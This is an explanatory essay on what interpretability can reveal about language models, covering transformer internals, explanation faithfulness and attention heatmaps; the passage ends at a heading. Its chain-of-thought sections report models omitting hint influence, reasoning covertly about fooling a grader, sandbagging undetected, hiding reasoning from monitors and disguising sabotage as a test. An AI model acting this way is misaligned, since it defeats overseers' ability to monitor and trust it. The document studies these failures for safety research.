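# What Interpretability Can and Cannot Show About What a Language Model Is Doing

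## What can be inspected inside a language model, and the claim that this is everything

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Chatbots and coding agents produce their answers by running such a network repeatedly, one piece at a time. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain how these networks arrive at their outputs, and mechanistic interpretability is the branch that studies the calculations inside them. The results bear on practical decisions. A company about to release a model can test how it behaves, but good behaviour in tests could have several internal explanations, some more worrying than others.

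Some people think there is little to discover inside a language model. They argue that a model is a file of numbers, and that nothing in it is hidden because anyone with the file can inspect the input tokens, the attention weights and the output probabilities. How far they are right depends on what the network computes and on what a person learns by inspecting it.

### One prompt through a transformer

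Most well-known language models are transformers, a design from 2017. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) lists OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude as "decoder-only" transformers, in which each position in the text can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary, giving about five numbers. The model looks up each number in a table to get the token's embedding, which is a vector, or list, of several thousand numbers. Each position then has its own running vector, called the residual stream, and every layer of the network reads from that vector and adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues,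 2021) compares the stream to a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, and at any depth it is the embedding plus whatever the earlier layers added.

Each layer has two halves. The first is a set of attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions to the current one. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. In the formulation that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use, one head computes

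$$a_{i,j} = \operatorname{softmax}_{j \le i}\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \text{head}(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j W_V W_O .$$

The matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ hold weights, which are numbers set by training, and $d_h$ is the width of the head. The first equation scores every visible position $j$ against the current position $i$. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, which gives attention weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The second equation passes each visible position's stream through $W_V$ and $W_O$, multiplies each result by its attention weight, and adds them up. This sum goes into the stream at position $i$.

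Suppose that at the word "is" some head gives "France" an attention weight of 0.7. The weight shows where the head drew information from. $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information it took, such as the country, the capital letter, or the fact that the word is a noun. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head draws from and what it takes are completely separable questions.

The second half of the layer is the MLP, short for multi-layer perceptron, which handles each position on its own:

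$$\text{MLP}(x_i) = g(x_i W_{\text{in}})\, W_{\text{out}} .$$

Here $W_{\text{in}}$ produces a long list of scores, $g$ is a simple nonlinear function that lets some through and suppresses others, and $W_{\text{out}}$ converts the result into a vector that is added to the stream. Each number in the output of $g$ is a neuron. Ferrando and colleagues describe a common interpretation in which each column of $W_{\text{in}}$ detects a pattern and the matching row of $W_{\text{out}}$ contains what to add when that pattern appears.

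After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream at the final position into a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, called the next-token distribution, and a competent model should give "Paris" a large share. The computation so far involves no chance, and Berzanskis, in *Executable Language*, likens this core function to sin(x), which always gives the same output for the same input. Separate software then chooses a token, often at random in proportion to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. All the numbers the model computes along the way, as opposed to its stored weights, are its activations.

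### Access and explanation

In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US President, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem, and that this ensured the integrity of open models. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* quotes the statement and reports that interpretability researchers at the leading laboratories flatly rejected it.

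*LLMs are Not Impossible to Understand*, an essay that a programmer published on 23 May 2025, makes a more careful version of the claim: "We built these models. We understand the math that goes into them". The author grants that following a particular input through a model is hard, and objects mainly to people who call the workings unknowable. The author argues that someone who writes a program in C knows what it does without ever reading the machine code the compiler produces.

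Much of this is correct. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can read every weight, record every activation, repeat the run with the same software and random seed, and change any number to see what happens. No neuroscientist has that kind of access to a brain. But this access requires open weights. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) lists GPT-4's width and number of attention heads as "not disclosed" in its model comparison, whereas OLMo-2 comes with its training data and code as well as its weights.

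The argument fails in its comparison with C. The programmer can ignore the machine code because somebody first wrote the C, which describes what the program does in terms a person can follow, but nobody wrote such a description for a language model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) observes that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Elhage and colleagues draw the software comparison in the opposite direction, likening their aim to that of a programmer who has only the compiled binary and tries to recover readable source code from it.

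Researchers can have access to every number in a network and still not understand how it works, even when the network is tiny. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock face. People would do this with ordinary carrying, but the network used a method based on the Fourier transform, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

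The opposite claim, that nobody understands how these models work, is just as popular but too strong if taken literally, because engineers know the equations above exactly and researchers have found some of the mechanisms. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) called the models' inner workings "a black box, even to the technology's creators", and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". Amodei's essay also describes mechanisms that his company had found, such as the steps by which a model gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin. His narrower point is that a person who looks inside a model sees billions of numbers whose working is not obvious. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, still describe many questions about mechanism as highly debated.

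The two slogans hardly contradict each other, because "we understand the math" is about access to the numbers and "nobody knows how they work" is about having an explanation of them. Sharkey and colleagues offer a usable test for the second: a person understands a network's decision-making when knowing its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal such as controlling it. Replaying the model fails this test because it yields the right output only by repeating the whole calculation, and it doesn't show what would happen on an input nobody has tried.

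We can read every number in the residual stream and still explain very little. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the entire stream, with matching rotations of every matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged even though every number in the stream could be different. What the stream represents therefore cannot depend on the value of the 17th number or the 2,000th.

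### Counting the numbers in one open model

People who call a language model transparent usually list its tokens, attention weights and output probabilities. We can calculate how much of the computation these cover. Qwen3-8B, a small model that Alibaba released in 2025, is a good example because its design is fairly ordinary. Its configuration file on Hugging Face, a site for sharing open models, specifies 36 layers, a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, 32 attention heads of width 128, an MLP width of 12,288 and a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens.

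Two departures from the textbook equations affect the count. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists grouped-query attention, in which several heads share their keys and values (the vectors $x_j W_K$ and $x_j W_V$), so 32 heads need only 8 sets. It also lists SwiGLU, a kind of MLP that computes two lists and multiplies them together. Code in EasyDeL, a third-party software library, computes a "gate" list and an "up" list, then projects their product back down to the width of the stream.

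For the last position of a five-token prompt, the numbers come out as follows.

| Quantity at one position | Per layer | Whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | – | 4,096 |
| Residual stream, after attention and after MLP | 8,192 | 294,912 |
| Queries, keys and values | 6,144 | 221,184 |
| Attention output, before and after $W_O$ | 8,192 | 294,912 |
| MLP gate, up and product | 36,864 | 1,327,104 |
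| MLP output | 4,096 | 147,456 |
| **Internal vectors, total** | **63,488** | **2,289,664** |
| Attention weights | 160 | 5,760 |
| Next-token probabilities | – | 151,936 |
| Tokens | – | 5 |

The tokens, attention weights and probabilities are 157,701 of the 2,447,365 numbers, or 6.4 per cent. Nearly all of these are probabilities, and the attention weights make up about a quarter of one per cent of the 2,447,365. The table omits rescaled copies and a few other intermediate values, which would lower the 6.4 per cent share further if included.

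The percentage is a poor measure of how well a model can be understood, because it depends on the length of the prompt. Each extra token adds 1,152 attention weights at the current position (36 layers times 32 heads), while the internal vectors there stay the same size. With 1,000 tokens in view, the familiar quantities make up 36 per cent of the total. From 1,988 tokens on, the attention weights alone outnumber the values in the internal vectors, and at 40,960 tokens, the longest input in the configuration file, the familiar share passes 95 per cent. Yet a long prompt does not make a model easy to understand. The five tokens and the stored weights also determine every other number in the table, so in a strict sense they already contain everything, but they do not explain any of it.

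The familiar list of tokens, attention weights and probabilities leaves out the content that the attention heads move and everything inside the MLP layers, which account for about 60 per cent of the numbers in the table. It covers only the model's input and output, and which positions each head drew on.

In some newer models, even that record is incomplete. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a model family in which three quarters of the layers use attention that reaches back only 4,096 tokens. *Coordinated Mixed-Precision KV Cache Quantization for Efficient LLM-based Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes 48 of Qwen3.8-27B's 64 layers as using linear attention, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of computing an ordinary attention weight for each earlier token.

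Recording all 2.4 million numbers would fix the omission, but the numbers have no labels. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, perhaps because networks represent more features than they have dimensions, a hypothesis called superposition. Someone still has to propose what the numbers mean, and other people need a way to check the proposal.

### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

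*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities of explanations that researchers had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either quality without the other. If engineers train an add-on program to imitate human-written explanations, its output will probably sound sensible, but nothing ensures that it reflects what the model did. The paper illustrates the danger with a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation of that prediction. The worst outcome may be an explanation that misdescribes the model but persuades the judge.

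An explanation can also be useful without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would trust the sensible-looking highlights, distrust the silly ones, and make better decisions as a result, even though every highlight gives a false account of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject human judgement as a test of faithfulness, because anyone who could tell by reading an explanation whether it matched the model would already understand the model. They warn against assuming that methods reputed to be inherently interpretable, such as attention, are faithful.

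They also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation simplifies the model, so it loses information and will be wrong about the model on some inputs. They propose asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or range of inputs. This is sensible for most purposes but less suited to safety, because the rare inputs on which the explanation fails may be the ones that matter.

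### Four strengths of claim

Testing faithfulness usually requires interventions as well as observation. An intervention is a change that a researcher makes to an internal value or part of the input to see how the output changes. Ablation is an intervention that removes a component's contribution, for instance by replacing it with an average.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder to explain why the difference matters. The lowest rung concerns associations, or whether A and B go together. The middle rung concerns interventions, or whether changing A changes B. The top rung concerns counterfactuals, or whether changing A would have changed B for a particular input. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the next. The paper's running example is refusal, where a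 model declines a harmful request, and it sets out four increasingly strong claims about it.

1. **Information is present.** A researcher can tell from the activations at some layer whether the model will refuse. For Joshi and colleagues this shows that refusal is decodable from that layer and no more. Something earlier in the network might drive both the activations and the refusal, with the layer itself playing no part.
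2. **The model uses it.** The researcher replaces those activations with others, and the model refuses more often or less often. The result holds for the prompts and the replacement values that the researcher tried.
3. **This mechanism produces the behaviour.** A particular set of components does the work, over a stated range of prompts. A successful intervention falls short of this, since it neither singles out *the* refusal mechanism nor shows that the finding will survive a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals). Rival mechanisms that fit the same results have to go.
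4. **Nothing else relevant is there.** No second route to the behaviour exists, and no unusual phrase in a prompt switches refusal off. This is a claim of absence, and it covers every part of the model and every input.

Researchers can find strong evidence that information is present in a model without finding evidence that the model uses it. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) reports experiments on three models whose decisions shifted when the prompt contained a certain cue. The experiments tested whether the models' explanations of their own decisions drew on that cue internally. Cue-related structure was easy to find, and one method recovered it from the activations almost perfectly. But none of the three methods in the main analysis gave evidence of causal use that held up against its own control.

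*What Would Falsify It?* takes each failed test to support only "not established" for the pathway it examined, because three methods do not cover every pathway a network might have. The failed tests therefore do not show that the explanations made no use of the cue. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look, weigh and feel the same until a magnet comes near. Finding a mechanism shows that it exists, but a researcher who finds nothing must also show that the search would have found the mechanism had it been there.

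"The model holds no secrets" is a claim of this last, most demanding kind. Access to the numbers makes it possible to work on any of the four claims, but access alone does not establish even that a given piece of information is present.

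## What outputs, probabilities and written reasoning show

Most people who deal with a language model see only what it writes, and some also see the probabilities behind each token. Both are good evidence about behaviour. If the next-token distribution after "The capital of France is" gives "Paris" 0.9, software that samples in proportion to the probabilities will write "Paris" nine times in ten. Longer answers follow by multiplication. For an answer made of the tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ after a prompt $c$,

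$$P(t_1,\dots,t_n \mid c) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} P(t_k \mid c, t_1,\dots,t_{k-1}).$$

Someone could know this distribution after every possible text, and so know exactly how the model behaves, without necessarily learning anything about how it calculates. People can test only a tiny sample of texts and infer the rest, because the vocabulary of Qwen3-8B allows about $8 \times 10^{25}$ prompts of just five tokens.

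### Two programs with the same probabilities

Two hypothetical programs complete sums such as "57 + 68 =" and treat each whole number from 0 to 999 as one token. One looks up the answer in a table that covers all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. The other adds the units, carries a ten if needed, and moves to the next column. Each program gives its answer a probability of 0.99 and spreads the other 0.01 evenly over the remaining numbers. If the lookup program finds no entry, it gives every number the same probability.

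| Prompt | Lookup table | Addition procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 57 + 68 = | 125, at 0.99 | 125, at 0.99 |
| 99 + 99 = | 198, at 0.99 | 198, at 0.99 |
| 157 + 68 = | every number, at 0.001 | 225, at 0.99 |

A tester who stays below 100 cannot tell the programs apart, no matter how precisely they record the probabilities. To tell them apart, the tester needs to try only one sum outside the table.

More testing does not always help, though. If a program instead starts at the larger number and counts up by ones, it will agree with column addition on every sum, so no output can distinguish the two. A real example is the small transformer that learned modular addition by a Fourier method, which gives the same answers as ordinary carrying.

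If two procedures agree on every input, the difference between them doesn't matter to someone who only wants the sums. But testers know only that the procedures agree on the inputs they tried. Suppose somebody alters the addition procedure so that it answers 126 to "57 + 68 =" and is correct everywhere else. A tester who draws 1,000 of the 10,000 sums at random has a 90 per cent chance of missing the error.

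### What a probability says about confidence

A model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 is predicting how likely that word is to come next in the text. This probability can be higher or lower than the model's confidence that Paris is the capital of France.

Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6 and "the" 0.25, because "the city of Paris" is also a natural continuation. The 0.6 understates how strongly the model favours Paris as the answer. Adding up the probabilities of all the continuations that express that answer would give a fairer figure. Length also lowers an answer's probability. An answer of 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.98, has a probability of only about 0.36 as a whole, even if every likely alternative means the same thing.

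Written reasoning can make the probability of the final answer misleadingly high. Once a model has written "so the answer must be B", B may get a probability of 0.99 simply because any other letter would contradict that sentence. The same model might answer C in half of its other attempts at the question. Rerunning the question many times and counting the answers gives a better measure of the answer's stability than the last token's probability does. The prompt can also mislead. If it imitates a badly researched quiz, a false answer may be the most likely next token regardless of what information the model has stored about the subject.

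Researchers can still check whether the probabilities track accuracy. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 70 per cent of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70 per cent are right. Multiple-choice questions suit this test because each claim has a single letter, which avoids most of the problem of wording. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 found that the model was very well calibrated on such questions before OpenAI trained it to be an assistant, and much less so afterwards. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between probability and accuracy, rose from 0.007 to 0.074. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that learning to predict text pushes a model towards calibration, whereas benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know" reward confident guessing. The same probability may therefore correspond to different levels of accuracy in different versions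 of a model.

Even good calibration would not show whether a particular answer is right. A program that assigned a probability of 70 per cent to every answer and got 70 per cent of them right would be perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities would not help anyone pick out the wrong answers.

### Hints that models use and do not mention

Many current models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer, sometimes for thousands of tokens. The model produces this text in the same way as any other output, and it could be plausible without being faithful to how the model reached its answer, even though it seems to explain the answer in ordinary language and looks like much richer evidence than a list of probabilities.

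To test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers usually plant a hint in the prompt. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples. In one version they reordered the options in the examples so that the correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on the new question, including when it was wrong. Such biases cut accuracy by as much as 36 per cent. In their written explanations, the models gave other reasons for the biased answers. Turpin and colleagues read 426 of these explanations and found only one that mentioned the bias.

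Those models reasoned only because the prompt asked them to. In 2025 Anthropic repeated the test on two models trained to reason at length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. It inserted six kinds of hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer, or attached data that contained the answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time on average and R1 39 per cent, though these rates were much higher than in 2023.

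*Lie to Me* (2026) applies the design to 12 models and 498 questions. Each model first answers a question without a hint, and the researchers record its answer and full chain of thought. They then append a hint that points to a particular answer and run the question again. They count the hint as influential only if the model switches to the answer that the hint pointed to. For those cases alone, a two-stage classifier checks whether the chain of thought explicitly acknowledges or refers to the hint.

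With six types of hint, the design calls for 5,976 runs without a hint and 35,856 with one. The hint counted as influential in 10,276 of the hinted runs, or 29 per cent, and an admission rate describes only those. The rate leaves out every run in which the model would have chosen the hinted answer anyway, even if the hint made that choice firmer.

The rule for influence can also err in the other direction. Suppose a model answers B in 70 per cent of attempts and C in 30 per cent, with or without the hint. It answers B in the first run, without the hint, and C by chance in the second, where the hint points to C. Under the rule, the hint influenced this answer, so a chain of thought that never mentions the hint counts as unfaithful, although the hint had no effect. Anthropic's 2025 study adjusted for this by measuring how often models switched to some other answer that the hint did not favour.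 Running each question many times, with and without the hint, would address the problem more directly.

How much an omission shows is also debatable. A chain of thought is working-out, and nobody asked the models to list everything that affected them. A hint could tilt a model's answer without figuring in any step of its reasoning, just as people are influenced by things they never notice. This is a fair defence against the charge of lying, but it doesn't much help a reader who wants to know why the model answered as it did. The reader has decent evidence that a hint played a part if the answer changes with the hint and the reasoning discusses it, but a failure to mention the hint is only weak evidence that it played no part.

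The problem persists in newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, includes tests in which a second model reads Astra's reasoning and judges whether a planted change influenced the answer. In one set of health questions, the planted change was a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave a rationale that looked independent of the opinion. Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, even though its reasoning revealed less about the opinion's influence than Sol's did.

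OpenAI also ran tests in which the monitor had to identify the steps a model took or detect misbehaviour such as cheating on a coding task. The score combines the share of true cases the monitor catches with the share of harmless cases it clears. If the two are multiplied, a monitor that catches 80 per cent and clears 90 per cent scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero. Monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra writing shorter reasoning, and sometimes almost none. The gap narrowed when both models wrote at length, but did not close in every test.

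### How much models can solve without writing it down

A plain transformer can do only a limited amount of work between one token and the next. In Qwen3-8B, each position passes through 36 layers. Information moves only upwards through them, whether it stays at one position or an attention head copies it to a later one. For a result in the top layer to get back to the bottom, the model has to write a token, which then enters the network as input. A calculation with too many consecutive steps to fit in the layers must therefore pass through the text. (A design that ran some of its layers repeatedly before each token would have more room.)

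The measured amount of reasoning that a model can do within its layers, without writing any of it down, rose sharply in 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Astra mathematics competition problems and allowed it no written reasoning. Astra had a time horizon of 30.9 minutes, meaning that it solved half of the problems that take people about that long. The horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.6 minutes. The institute warned that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which could have inflated its figure. A lot of them would have to have been there to explain a more than eightfold increase, but the figure covers only one kind of mathematics and may not carry over to other tasks, such as planning a cyberattack.

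OpenAI saw the same trend in its own tests. With reasoning switched off, Astra could do far more than earlier models, even on tasks where it had to answer immediately with a number and so couldn't include its working in the answer. OpenAI had no plans to offer customers that setting, but even with reasoning switched on, Astra produced empty or nearly empty chains of thought more often than Sol.

Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) similarly describes Claude Mythos 5.2 as much better than previous Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers had already used attribution graphs to glimpse mental arithmetic and planning inside earlier models.

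A model's unwritten reasoning can also be about the people checking it. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, by the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a training episode in which an earlier Anthropic model reasoned internally about how to disguise its actions from the grader but wrote none of this in its scratchpad. Only evidence from inside the model could support this account, because the reasoning was not written down.

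### Control over the written text

Even a long chain of thought is poor evidence if the model can control what it writes there. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought, even when told about monitoring. That reassured many people for a time, but some models now show much more control. The test pairs a benchmark problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain keywords. In chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied 1.7 per cent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 per cent and Astra 60.9 per cent.

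In one of the problems, models had to name the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" and were told to think about anything else. GPT-5.5 and Sol both named William Clark, Ronald Reagan's Interior Secretary, in their reasoning. Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and a ceramic mug near the window, and then answered correctly. This shows that the text in the reasoning channel can have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. It does not show that Astra could do a long calculation while writing about something unrelated, because the question only required recalling a name.

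Astra's control over its chains of thought increased during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful answers, but the cause is uncertain. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise the content of the chains of thought directly. It found that control rose together with the ability to do tasks without written reasoning. A model that needs the text less for its calculations may have more freedom over what to write there, but the correlation alone cannot confirm this.

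Written reasoning can also be hard for outsiders to understand or obtain. The AI Security Institute found that Astra's reasoning was compressed and contained more phrases of unclear meaning than its predecessors' reasoning did. Users of the model see summaries instead of the raw text, and up to 80 per cent of these summaries were missing in the institute's long simulated cyberattacks.

### When a task is too hard to do silently

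The hint experiments, however, test a case in which the model hardly needs to write anything, since copying an answer from a hint takes almost no work. If a task has more steps than the model can perform in its layers, the steps have to appear in the text, where a monitor can read them. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who made this argument in 2025, distinguished reasoning that merely rationalises an answer from reasoning that computes it. They found that models struggled to evade monitors when the forbidden task was hard enough to require the second kind.

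OpenAI tested the argument with Astra. It gave the model a software job and a secret mathematics problem, and told it to hide the numerical answer in its code without a monitor noticing. OpenAI chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, so that it could not solve them without writing out its reasoning. Sol failed almost completely on some problems that it could solve when they were its only task. Astra solved them, but a monitor checking its reasoning and actions for irrelevant mathematics detected the side task every time.

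This is the best evidence here that written reasoning still carries information a monitor can use. It suggests that Astra cannot do a long calculation hidden in unrelated text, which researchers call steganography. But it shows only that a monitor which knew what to look for found no such calculation on a particular set of problems. An ordinary monitor has to watch for many kinds of misbehaviour at once, without knowing which will occur.

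The reply also applies only to misbehaviour that takes a lot of reasoning, and some of the most worrying kinds take little. One example is sandbagging, or doing badly on a test on purpose. OpenAI told both models to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When it also told them to avoid detection, a monitor reading their reasoning caught nearly all of the questions on which Sol had sandbagged, but less than 11 per cent of Astra's. Picking a wrong letter takes no more steps than picking the right one, so a model doesn't need to write out its plan to sandbag.

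A model that can use tools can also do longer tasks without a chain of thought. In another experiment, OpenAI instructed Astra to break into a planted server. When OpenAI did not mention monitoring, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught every successful attack. OpenAI then added a message saying that such a monitor was present and could not see tool calls, but did not ask Astra to hide anything. Detection fell substantially, and some successful attacks contained no reasoning tokens, even at the highest reasoning settings. A model can issue a command, read the result and issue the next command, so the commands and results serve as its working memory. A monitor that could see them caught every attack.

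Monitoring therefore works much better with access to a model's actions than with its reasoning alone, at least when the actions are as incriminating as a break-in. Sandbagging leaves no such trace, because a wrong answer looks the same whether or not the model could have done better. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring had access to the full record of the multiple-choice test, apart from the instruction to sandbag, and flagged almost none of it for either model.

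A monitor can miss sabotage even with a complete record of what the model wrote and did. OpenAI asked Astra to sabotage a reconstruction of its own systems while doing a legitimate coding task. A specialised monitor with access to Astra's reasoning and actions caught nearly all of these attempts. In one that it missed, Astra redirected a request to an unmonitored server and described the change as an isolated test within genuine benchmark work. The monitor relied on this description even though the record also included the redirect itself.

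## What attention weights show

Unlike written reasoning, attention weights are part of the calculation that produces each token. They also look easy to read, because software can display them as shading over the text, and the darkest words appear to be the ones that mattered. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) notes that these shaded maps resemble the way people read, which helps explain why researchers adopted them early.

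### Different heatmaps for the same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether readers should trust attention heatmaps. One of their examples is a movie review that ends by calling the film a waste of time. A model gives the review a score of 0.01 for positive sentiment, with a lot of its attention on "waste". Jain and Wallace held the rest of the model fixed and found another set of attention weights that concentrates on "was" and also gives 0.01. The two heatmaps would lead readers to credit different words for the same score.

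The model in this example is much simpler than a transformer. A recurrent encoder reads the review word by word in both directions and produces a vector $h_t$ for each word. A single attention layer gives each word a weight $\alpha_t$, and the model adds up the weighted vectors and turns the sum into a prediction:

$$\hat y = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t s_t\Big), \qquad s_t = \theta \cdot h_t .$$

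The vector $\theta$ comes from training, and $\sigma$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. In the second form, each word has a single score $s_t$, and the prediction depends only on the weighted average of those scores. If $s_t$ is −4.6 at both "waste" and "was", moving all the attention from one to the other leaves the prediction at 0.01.

Many such changes are usually possible. The average review in this dataset, IMDB, has 179 words. New weights must add up to 1 and give the same weighted average, which leaves 177 dimensions in which they can vary, as long as none falls below zero. Jain and Wallace searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. For many texts, they found weights almost as far from the originals as their measure of distance allows. Even randomly shuffling the weights often changed the output very little.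 For the review above, the median change in output over 100 shuffles was 0.006.

Hospital records were a partial exception. When a model judged that a patient had diabetes, shifting its attention to other words did change the prediction. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in such a record determine the answer, so no other words can replace them.

### Words that the encoder has already mixed

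The same paper compares attention with two other measures of a word's importance. One is the gradient, or how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in the word. The other is how much the output changes when researchers delete the word. Jain and Wallace compared the resulting word rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently.

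On IMDB, attention and gradients had a mean tau of 0.37, so they agreed on about 68 per cent of pairs. Jain and Wallace then replaced the recurrent encoder with a simple one that processes each word on its own, so that the model just averages the words, weighted by attention. Tau rose to 0.65, or agreement on about 82 per cent of pairs. The difference was larger for newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, where tau was around 0.1 with the recurrent encoder and 0.65 with the simple one.

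Gradients and deletions are also imperfect standards, as Jain and Wallace acknowledge, and the many irrelevant words in a long text add noise to tau. But that noise would also have lowered tau for the simple encoder. The more likely cause is that the recurrent encoder mixes information from different words before the attention layer weighs them. By then, the vector at "waste" contains information from the rest of the review, and the vectors at other words contain information about "waste".

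Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, found further evidence of this. They took classifiers that weigh the sentences of a document, set the highest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. For comparison, they also removed a random weight. On four datasets, 84 to 90 per cent of documents kept the same predicted class after either removal. Only 8 to 12 per cent changed class when the highest weight was removed but not when the random one was. So few changes are surprising because these models typically had ten or fewer sentences to weigh.

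Some of this is harmless redundancy, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which would be enough to classify it. But the result also depended on the encoder. In versions that weighed words directly, the class changed after far fewer removals when the encoder mixed only neighbouring words, and after fewer still when there was no encoder. The highest weight usually had more effect than a random one, so attention was a noisy but somewhat useful guide to importance. Gradients often identified a decisive set of words after fewer removals.

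### The case for attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but made two objections to the search for alternative weights. First, a component trained together with the rest of the model computes the weights. Jain and Wallace bypassed that component and picked new weights separately for each text, so they did not show that any working model would produce them. Second, a prediction can have more than one explanation, so finding another does not rule out the original heatmap as one of them.

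The first objection is stronger. A search over hypothetical weights shows that the final layer would produce the same prediction with them, but the model never used those weights. The second objection is more useful to people who want a plausible account of a prediction than to people who want to know which words it depended on. If attention on "waste" and attention on "was" give the same result, the weights alone cannot establish that the prediction depended on "waste".

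Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the models needed attention at all by retraining them with every attention weight fixed at the same value. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a classifier finds more of the true cases with fewer false alarms. On AG News, a set of news articles, F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, while on the diabetes records it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. AG News is therefore a poor test of the value of attention, since models with uniform weights performed almost as well on it.

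To answer their own first objection, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second recurrent model, the adversary, to imitate the original model's predictions on every text while keeping its attention weights as different as possible from the original's. On several datasets, the adversary was as accurate as the original and had clearly different weights, but the weights could not differ as much as in Jain and Wallace's search without hurting the predictions.

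To test whether the adversary's weights were as informative as the original's, they then built a simple model that processes each word independently of its neighbours and forced it to use weights from elsewhere. Its F1 scores were as follows.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST (film-review sentences) | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
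| The simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's weights helped the simple model more than the weights it learned for itself, so they were not arbitrary. The adversary's weights did much worse on every dataset except anaemia. The diabetes comparison is a little unfair, because the adversary at that setting was less accurate than the original, with an F1 of 0.690 against 0.775. The IMDB comparison is cleaner, because the adversary scored 0.905 on its own, about the same as the original. With the adversary's weights, the simple model scored only 0.700 on IMDB.

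This test measures whether the weights fall on words that are informative by themselves. The adversary may have predicted well with its weights on uninformative words because its encoder had moved the useful information to those positions, where the simple model could not use it. That would be the same mixing that undermined the heatmaps. The original weights do carry information about which words matter for the task, but this doesn't show that the model's prediction depended on those words. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that their adversaries are a reason for caution for anyone who wants one true, faithful explanation from attention.

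### Attention in a deep transformer

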